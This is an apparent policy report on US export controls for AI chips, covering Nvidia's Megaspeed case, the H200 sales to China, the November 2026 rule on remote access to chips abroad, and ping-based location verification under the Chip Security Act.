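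Nvidia's ban had a serious weakness, though. A supplier can cut off a customer without any official notice or entry on a government screening list, as The Legal 500 points out, so a distributor that checked Megaspeed against the Entity List would have found nothing. In November 2025, five months after the ban, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records cited in Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. That is about a sixth of all the hardware Bloomberg had traced to the company. Even if they ran only as fast as the older H100, those processors could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in 17 days.

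Nvidia says it ended all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. This could be true if the processors came through other companies or had left Nvidia before the ban. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, including Speedmatrix in Malaysia. An Entity List decision in mid-2025 would have warned the other sellers too.

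Nvidia's records had gaps as well. The company told the US government that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centers and found the hardware where it should be. Bloomberg compared Nvidia's count with trade records and found that the count was about 50,000 chips short because it left out chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but would not give a number. An investigator who starts from the supplier's sales records can miss the same chips.

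### Why the government took so long

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 13, 2026 that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, and that Commerce "has the pen". The joint chronology, released a few days later, credited Commerce's investigators but did not explain why the department had held back. In RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), McGuire said the facts "just don't add up".

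The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, gives the most detailed account of this period. In late summer 2025, after Singaporean police had questioned Alice Huang and barred her from leaving the country, Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, to ask whether the bureau was involved. In the following weeks, BIS staff learned that they had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, and that they could not mention Megaspeed in outside communications. Teter separately asked a BIS employee for a meeting. The employee declined, and Kessler told the staff to keep handling the case according to the rules. Late in 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause, and BIS made no further progress, although Bloomberg's sources say it had enough evidence to act.

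This sequence looks bad for Nvidia but does not prove that Teter's call caused the delay. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* makes the same point about the transfer to the Justice Department, and adds that there is no evidence that Kessler ordered staff to share information or change their findings. BIS says it follows the rules in all its enforcement. Nvidia says it talks to officials to answer their questions and pass on what it learns in the field.

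*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, so Megaspeed may simply have benefited from a general pause. Prosecutors might also have wanted BIS to avoid alerting a suspect, but that would be a weak reason here, since agents had already interviewed the chief executive.

Waiting for prosecutors had a drawback whatever the outcome, because no government measure aimed at Megaspeed stopped it from buying while the criminal inquiry went on. To put a company on the Entity List, officials only have to determine that it is acting against US security or foreign policy interests, whereas a prosecutor has to persuade a jury.

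BIS blacklisted Megaspeed on November 23, 2026, after two years of investigation. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said Commerce still had to explain the delay to Congress.

McGuire also doubts that the decision will do much. The Entity List normally covers only goods that fall under US export rules, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS has given some Chinese companies a designation called Footnote 4, which extends the restriction to foreign goods made with US technology, but it did not give Megaspeed one. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* answers that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that BIS will now deny Megaspeed a license by default. This answer seems right for the most powerful chips, but the gap still affects weaker ones.

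### Did Megaspeed's chips reach China?

The public evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported that Chinese companies installed at least one GB300 rack and one GB200 server in a Shanghai data center with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Both products contain Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, and shipping either to China required a US license. The rack came to light because its owner had pledged it as security for a bank loan and the lender's filings included its serial number. Jensen Huang once said such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle. It is still unclear how this one got to Shanghai.

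Megaspeed's internal documents record $13.3 billion of contracts, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*. They show how close a customer can come to owning chips it officially rents. Apex, Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary, placed a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems under an agreement to buy computing power, and paid a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for another 615. Both amounts come to about $3.45 million per system, so the deposit was apparently the full price. Apex could not have bought the chips itself without a license, because its parent company is Chinese. The Commerce Department blacklisted both Apex and Megaspeed. Megaspeed's documents do not identify the end users or show any hardware going to China. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and that it will use every legal avenue to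 protect its rights.

Megaspeed says that inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations, and that Singapore closed its own investigation earlier in 2026 without acting against the company. The Straits Times describes the Singaporean investigation as still open. Megaspeed is one of the two cases that dominate Epoch AI's list of diverted chips, so if its hardware stayed in Southeast Asia, estimates based on that list are too high.

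### How Nvidia won permission to sell the H200

While US agents were investigating smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia was asking the White House to legalize more of the trade. It had seen some success with the H20, the weaker chip it designed for China. In April 2025, the White House shelved H20 restrictions that officials had been preparing for months, after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. One of the two sources for KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025) said the change came after Nvidia promised new investment in US data centers. But the administration restricted the chip later that month.

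Fortune (2025) reported that Huang lobbied through much of 2025 for permission to sell the H200 to China and met Republican senators days before Trump's decision. Mike Rounds called the discussion healthy. John Kennedy, who sits on the Banking Committee, skipped the meeting. *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* (Savov) reports that when Trump announced the approval on December 8, he pointed out that Nvidia had moved on to better chips and said this would preserve the American lead.

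Nvidia also took part in settling the license conditions, which were still undecided. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) summarizes a Semafor report on a call in January 2026. On the call, Teter told more than a dozen officials that he was with Trump and Huang, and that the president wanted quick progress. The officials' draft required sellers to know a buyer's cloud customers before shipping, and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Teter called the first requirement a deal-killer. Nvidia wanted to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands.

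This was a large change. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated speed. At that speed, a customer with 3,000 H200s would need about 97 days for a 10^25 FLOP training run. A customer with 30,000 would need less than ten days and might have avoided vetting under Nvidia's proposal. BIS says that it routinely works with companies on license conditions and that four departments approve the final versions.

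BIS's January rule on case-by-case approvals gave the government 25% of the revenue, which may not be legal. Kessler then pressed his staff to clear H200 exports faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

### What Washington approved and what Nvidia shipped

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell about 3.4 million AI chips to China. By May 11, BIS had approved nearly 880,000, about a quarter. According to Business Today, Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, while Tencent got permission for all 150,000 it requested. The Pentagon had put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies more than a year earlier. It briefly listed Alibaba in February, withdrew the listing, and listed it again in June, after BIS had approved the chips.

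The approved chips would have had at least as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. BIS had licensed more computing power in about five months than smugglers had moved in several years, which was equivalent to 660,000 H100s by Epoch AI's central estimate.

None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia made its first H200 sales to China in the quarter that ended in July, when they were less than 1% of its data center revenue. The next quarter, it booked $2.4 billion from these sales, or about 2.2%. In November, it told investors that it had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those Washington had already approved.

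At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion in sales represents about 80,000 chips. The earlier quarter's sales were probably below $1.1 billion, which adds fewer than 40,000. So by the end of October Nvidia had delivered perhaps an eighth of the number BIS approved.

The Chinese government was one reason sales started slowly. Business Today says that China "first allowed sales" in the quarter to July, at least three months after BIS began accepting applications under the January rule. Alibaba's request shows that Chinese companies wanted the chips, but they needed permission from both the Chinese and US governments. Nvidia blames a US review that took more than half a year and came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The number of licenses is therefore a poor measure of how much a policy has let through, and in this case overstates it several times over.

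### Do the controls help Huawei?

Huang's main argument against export controls is that they push China to build its own hardware, which could eventually challenge American companies. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* quotes him calling the controls a failure for this reason. He would rather Chinese developers built on American technology. Nvidia's sales to China would hold Huawei back only if they replaced Huawei's own sales, which depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or chips.

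China seems to be short of chips for now. Chris Miller, a historian of the semiconductor industry at Tufts University, told NPR in April 2025 that China could not make as many as it needed. He also said that the H20, which Nvidia had deliberately weakened, was better than many and perhaps most Chinese chips. Leading Chinese technology companies bought $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of that year because they expected a ban. In 2026 Chinese buyers asked for huge numbers of H200s, which also suggests a shortage, since the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chip. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, an extra Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power and takes almost no sales from Huawei.

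Huang's argument is stronger over the long term. Customers who cannot buy from Nvidia give Huawei money to expand and a reason to improve its software. Washington's reversals probably help Huawei too. The H20 was legal, then restricted, then legal again within a few months, so a Chinese company planning data centers years ahead would be unwise to depend on it.

But Beijing's limits on H200 purchases weaken his argument. They suggest that China's government will protect its own chipmakers whether or not the United States allows sales. It could admit only enough Nvidia chips to cover what Huawei cannot supply, and American licenses would then fill the shortage without slowing Huawei. The H200 sales lasted only two quarters, too short to test the long-run claim, but the evidence on the short-run question favors the controls.

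### Lobbying Congress and promising new checks

Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, said at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill in 2025. If he is right, that was about 0.2% of what Nvidia later earned from H200s in China in a single quarter. Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States, but he told Banks that he did not recall saying so.

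Money was only part of Nvidia's influence. Former congressional staff told Semafor that the company relied on the fact that most aides lacked the technical knowledge to question its claims about its chips. One said a committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices.

This influence had weakened by December 2026. According to Eastland, Banks's newer bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, described a version with a permanent ban. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. In Eastland's account, the ban would start one generation above the H200, so BIS could apparently keep licensing the H200 case by case.

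Nvidia has promised stricter checks of its own. On November 17 its board set up a committee to oversee export compliance. On November 30 the company said that neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can report where a chip is. Nvidia will also inspect hardware at customers' sites after delivery and appoint a chief compliance officer.

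The physical inspections could matter most because they would continue after the sale, which is when Megaspeed allegedly kept Nvidia away from some of its chips. But Fleet Intelligence so far covers a little over 100,000 of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirements or what will happen to customers who ignore them. Nvidia can also drop the requirements when political pressure eases, since no law yet mandates them.

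### What Nvidia knew and what it told investors

Huang said at a trade show in May 2025 that there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. He repeated this to Bloomberg in November 2025, five months after Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off. Before the Senate, he conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the problem was far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". He said his earlier statements had been truthful because Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips. He also said he could not recall when he learned of the decision not to sell to Megaspeed, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

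Liability depends on what the seller knew, so documents may matter more than Huang's memory. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded any letters in which Commerce warned Nvidia about Megaspeed. The Banking Committee has also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

Securities law offers another way to examine the same facts. On November 19, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed Nvidia to find out whether restricted chips or confidential information had reached China, and whether the company had misled investors about that risk. Export controls are federal, so a state cannot license chips or blacklist a buyer. Bonta is relying instead on California's corporate securities law, according to The Straits Times' *California probing if Nvidia misled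 investors on China risks*. The question under that law is whether Nvidia's public statements matched what it knew, so its reasons for banning Megaspeed could be important evidence even if no one proves that a particular chip was smuggled.

A state inquiry also does not depend on the federal administration. That administration approved the H200 sales, and its president pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang after he resigned in November. Bonta told Politico that he was not convinced federal officials would take appropriate action, according to Head Topics' *California Investigates Nvidia Over Jensen Huang Spy Allegations*. He has not accused Nvidia of breaking the law, and said he might issue more subpoenas depending on what the company hands over.

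## Renting restricted chips through data centers abroad

Megaspeed's business relied on a distinction in US export law. A Chinese company needed a license to receive an advanced AI chip, even in a third country, but until November 2026 it apparently did not need a license to use one over a network, which US officials call remote access.

### Why renting was legal

US export controls cover goods, software and technology that someone sends abroad or transfers there. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network falls outside these controls, and it repeated the advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives the results of a calculation without any hardware being shipped.

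The rules on renting became less clear in October 2023, when a new rule required a license for AI chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review notes that the text did not expressly address companies that only rented the chips. TikTok's developer, ByteDance, and Alibaba later applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, but the companies needed no such application to rent chips. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, citing the Financial Times, reported in November 2025 that both were using Southeast Asian data centers, and that Chinese training abroad had grown steadily since the United States restricted the H20 that April.

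BIS first warned foreign data centers, in May 2025, that training models for Chinese companies could require a license if the data centers knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025). Few operators would know of such a link for a commercial language model. BIS could also have put conditions on renting in the chip export licenses it granted, but it had not historically used this power (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

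### How much computing power renting supplies

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. IFP's total includes chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, from the Russian technology site ServerNews, reports IFP's forecast that rented capacity will rise from about 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Renting would then account for more than 40% of the growth in China's computing power. IFP published the forecast with a call for limits on renting, so the figures presumably assume no such limits.

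ChinaTalk made a similar estimate in November, that China rents about a fifth of its computing power, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. This implies a total of around 6 million, well above IFP's figure, so the two groups agree more closely on how much China rents than on how much it has at home. ChinaTalk also argues that renting matters more than its share suggests, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Counting only the clusters that could train the most advanced models, it estimates that a third of China's computing power is rented.

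Much of the evidence that Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad comes from monitoring data center sites. In the first ten months of 2026, sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. ChinaTalk considers their tenants likely to be Chinese. Three Johor sites hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, also found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

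Nobody has a full count of these rentals, because cloud companies do not have to report their customers. In April, ChinaTalk estimated China's total computing power only to within a factor of ten, and named remote access as one of the two largest sources of error. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's computing power. Rentals scattered across big cloud companies would not show up in a list of sites with Chinese tenants, so estimates based on such lists are more likely too low than too high.

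### What the November 2026 rule restricts

BIS's rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

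The rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if the sender knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted companies. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

TPP stands for total processing performance, the export rules' measure of speed times bit length, and aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit corresponds to about 750 of them:

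12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

National Law Review calculates that either 334 of Nvidia's B200s or four racks of 72 B300s each would also exceed the limit. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a license.

To see what a cluster at the limit could train, divide 12,000,000 by 16 bits. This gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes a little over a year:

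10^25 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 386 days

This is longer than the roughly nine months that Epoch AI treats as the practical maximum for a training run. But an 8-bit operation counts toward TPP as half a 16-bit one, so a developer who can train with 8-bit numbers gets twice as many operations per second under the same limit. If the chips stay equally busy, the run then takes about 193 days, which is within that maximum.

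BIS adds together everything that restricted companies use at one data center, and it treats "linked data centers" as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. It could hardly use them for one large training run, because connecting the sites would probably make them count as one data center. But it could use the separate sites for small experiments or to run finished models for users.

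### What sellers and operators must do

A seller needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. The rule strengthens this standard by requiring sellers to collect the data center's checks on its customers, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers used to have some reason not to ask about end use, and this presumption removes much of it.

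An operator that starts serving restricted companies above the limit after the chips are delivered needs its own license, even if another company imported them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers who ship without a license must warn the recipient about this requirement.

Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS guidance of December 1 set the deadline at February 17, 2027. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant", though BIS seems to mean the same 12,000,000 TPP. The rule also does not specify which prohibition these licenses would lift.

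BIS also claimed that some past renting had been illegal. It reads the 2023 rule as already requiring a license where a restricted company was the main remote user of a data center, with more than 50% of the computing power. It urged companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments "contestable". Operators can cite BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014, and guidance of May 31, 2026, in which BIS (2026) told bona fide data center operators who otherwise followed the rules that they did not have to stop their activities. BIS can reply that an operator serving mainly Chinese customers was not following the rules.

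The license requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil is separate from the limit on renting and applies whatever the chips are for. BIS will consider how effective each country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if monthly reports name the parties, their ultimate parents, and the type and number of chips. The limit on renting still applies to them, so a US cloud company in Johor needs a license to serve a large Chinese customer, just as a Malaysian one does. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a similar license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organizations.

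### What a cloud provider can see

These duties resemble the proposal by Heim, Fist and colleagues in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) to regulate AI through cloud companies. They wanted providers to secure their systems, keep records for governments, verify what customers were doing, and cut off those who broke the rules. They argued that providers could estimate the type of work and how much computing it used from information they mostly had already, without reading a customer's code or data.

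A provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because it bills for them. For example, 2,000 H100s rented for 60 days could perform about 10^25 FLOP at full rated speed, or about 4 × 10^24 at 40% utilization. The provider can therefore calculate the most computing that a training run in its own building could have used, but it cannot see what the same customer does with chips rented elsewhere.

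It is harder for a data center operator to tell what type of work a customer is doing. Training usually keeps a large group of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while activity from running a finished model for users tends to rise and fall with demand. Power meters and network equipment can detect these patterns, but they don't show what data a model was trained on or who will use it. A landlord who leases only space and electricity has even less information.

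The limit of 12,000,000 TPP applies to how much capacity a customer can use. Providers can read that in the contract, so they do not have to measure what the customer actually computed. Other parts of the rule require providers to know more. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers customers that train or supply models for restricted companies. A Singaporean developer with no Chinese owners could trigger the license requirement by training a model for a client in Shanghai, and its cloud provider would have to see the developer's sales contracts to find out.

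The exemption for recommender systems has the same problem. No license is needed if customers use the computing power only for software that ranks, filters or suggests products and content, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content. This matters a great deal in Johor, where DayOne runs the two largest sites. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this customer is ByteDance. ByteDance needs enormous computing power to recommend videos, but it could use the same chips to train a language model when demand for videos is low. BIS would have to rely on the customer's word or closely inspect what it runs on the chips. An exemption limited to a fixed number of chips would have been much easier to police.

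### Shell customers and operators outside US reach

BIS tried to anticipate front companies by covering indirect ownership and the ultimate parent, but a data center still has to find out who the owners are. Even C4ADS, which specializes in such research, could conclude only that Megaspeed's network of ultimate owners may have ties to China. An employee checking a new customer's form is unlikely to do better, particularly if the shares are in the name of someone with no visible connection to a Chinese company. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

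Providers can check whether a customer's order makes sense and who is paying for it. A new company with few employees and no product has little obvious use for 5,000 H100s. This check resembles comparing OBON's server purchases with its electricity supply, and it works best for the largest orders. A middleman could defeat it by spreading smaller contracts among several firms.

Foreign operators are also hard to punish. US authorities cannot easily fine one that has no American business, so their main threat is to refuse it more chips. This should work well against companies that are still expanding, such as those in Johor. It is less effective against a company that already has the chips it wants, because they will keep running for years and the company can earn more by renting them out than it loses by forgoing new ones. The 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts are already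 installed, and they could do a great deal of training before becoming obsolete, even if their owners could buy no more.

American operators are the easiest to influence. In early November 2026, before the rule existed, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern. That contract covered more than 130 times the number of H100s the rule now allows.

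The market's concentration also helps BIS. Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold 94% of the tracked capacity, so even BIS's small staff could examine most of the visible trade. BIS expects only about a hundred extra license applications a year. This advantage may not last, since tenants who lose their places in Johor have reason to look for smaller, untracked sites. A cluster at the limit needs only about one megawatt at the power per chip estimated for OBON's order, so it would fit easily inside an ordinary data center.

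### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia matters most to the rule because it has the largest sites. It already requires permits for US AI chips leaving or crossing its territory, and in November 2026 its trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Both measures are better suited to catching smugglers than to policing rentals. If a data center has imported 50,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 10,000, officials have good reason to ask where the others went. But if all 50,000 are running, the figures look normal whether the tenant is a Malaysian bank or ByteDance. To enforce the American limit, Malaysia would also need to collect the names of customers and their owners.

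Malaysia has reasons to hesitate before evicting the tenants the rule targets. They probably fill its biggest AI data centers, and losing them would cost local operators revenue for the sake of another country's law. But those operators need American permission to buy new chips, and the Commerce Department has threatened to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations. Malaysia will probably find it easier to share import and power data than to turn away tenants.

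Singapore's role is different because companies based there can control chips in other countries. Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex were both Singaporean. Singapore can therefore help most by providing evidence about ownership and payments. Its officials helped US agents with the Megaspeed inquiry, but routinely checking chip rentals would be a larger commitment because the limit comes from US law.

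### The case for the rule, and the objections

Supporters of restricting rentals argue that the United States restricted chips to limit the AI that Chinese companies can build, and that a rented chip trains a model just as well as an owned one. They say a ban on buying that still allows renting mostly changes where the data centers are.

ChinaTalk estimated how much the rule would delay China's growth in frontier computing power. In its model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require stopping somewhat more than half of the rented total. The share that the rule will stop is the largest unknown in the model and accounts for about half the spread in its results.

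A country can lag far behind in computing power while staying close in AI capability. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI training as China, yet leading Chinese models trail American ones by only about 6.5 months. IFP credits much of China's ability to keep up to distillation, the use of a stronger model's outputs to train another. Distillation reduces the computing power developers need to keep up, but they still need chips to serve their users.

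The first reports from China suggest that the rule is having some effect. Tencent's president told analysts that the rule would slow training of the company's Hunyuan models. Lin reports that if Moonshot, a Chinese developer, lost all its overseas capacity, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Another developer, Zhipu, was behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model a week after the rule took effect. Existing rentals run until February, so the rule is unlikely to explain all of that delay.

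Industry lawyers object mainly to the burden and the uncertainty. The limit is low enough to affect ordinary commercial customers, and sellers must vet companies they have no contract with. Operators in allied countries face the same demands as those in Johor. An operator that applies for a license to continue must also describe arrangements that BIS may consider to have been illegal since 2023. Some operators may stay silent as a result, and BIS would not get the information it most needs.

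Others doubt the strategy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen at first, but thinks switching to domestic chips could leave China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Washington may have had good reasons to leave renting open, since it let the government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept their business with American firms, and preserved leverage for later.

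The argument about pressure is the strongest of these, because a provider can end a rental contract but nobody can recall a chip after selling it. The argument about visibility is weak as things stand. CNAS (2026) found in June that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they knew with the government. Washington could have learned a good deal from Chinese rentals if it had required providers to report on them, but it never did.

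### Renting inside the United States

The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there are not exported and so need no export license. ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese developers will now rent there instead, and expects BIS to clarify the point. The Carnegie Endowment is less optimistic, saying that BIS has few tools under existing law to restrict remote access to US sites.

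Congress has considered a broader solution, the Remote Access Security Act. It would let BIS directly control remote use of US technology that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). BIS would no longer have to base its controls on the shipment of a chip, which could allow it to regulate rentals in Virginia as well as in Johor. The Senate text applies to fewer countries than the November rule. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists them as North Korea, China, Russia, Iran, Macau and Hong Kong.

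The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it has not become law. BIS had urged Congress to pass it, which may weaken the bureau's case if a court has to decide whether BIS could issue the November rule without the bill. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

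## Checking where a chip is: the Chip Security Act

The limit on renting, like the older rules on sales, depends on officials knowing which data center a chip is in. BIS has no routine way to find out once the chip is abroad. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach to the annual defense bill, would require exporters to adopt a way to show whether AI chips have gone illegally to China or another restricted country. The bill permits inspections and signed statements, but most of the debate has been about ping-based location verification, in which a chip responds to a message over a network and the delay shows how far away it could be.

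### How a delay limits distance

The manufacturer of an AI chip such as the H100 builds a secret key into the hardware, and the chip can use this key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip, but cannot forge one.

The check also needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends the signature back. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature. It uses a new number every time, so the chip's owner cannot record an answer and replay it.

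No signal can outrun light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal has to travel there and back. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fiber, according to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds over fiber, the chip can be no farther away than:

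200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and both the network equipment and the signing take time. But a smuggler could use a radio link, and radio signals travel through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum. A cautious inspector would therefore use that higher speed, which raises the maximum distance to 1,500 km.

A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the formula allows. A chip in China therefore cannot pass for one in Malaysia as long as its key stays inside it, although a slow network might make a chip in Malaysia look as if it could be in China.

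The precision needed depends on how far the country is from China. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the closest Chinese province, and light takes about 13 milliseconds to make the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a faster reply than that from a chip supposedly in Johor, the chip is not in China. Bangkok is a little over 800 km from the Chinese border, so a server there needs a reply within about 5 milliseconds. Both limits are easy to meet over a good local connection. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the border, so the limit there is under a millisecond, which is much harder to meet.

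The method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish neighboring data centers in Johor, but far more precise than officials need to rule out that a chip is in China.

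### Servers, networks and keys

Most of the engineering work goes into keeping the calculated maximum distance small. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends putting landmark servers in or near the main data center hubs, since even a reply with no added delay from 1,500 km away leaves a large area in which the chip could be. Congestion slows some replies, but the server can repeat the test and use the fastest, because one fast reply is enough. Repeating the test does not remove the time the chip takes to sign its reply. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, it adds 750 km to the maximum, assuming signals travel at the speed of light.

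Several servers can narrow the area further, because each one defines a circle and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes methods that estimate the chip's most likely position. One starts with a guess and adjusts it until it best fits all the measured delays. This can be more precise, but an owner could shift the estimate by delaying some replies and not others, so the overlapping circles are better evidence for enforcement.

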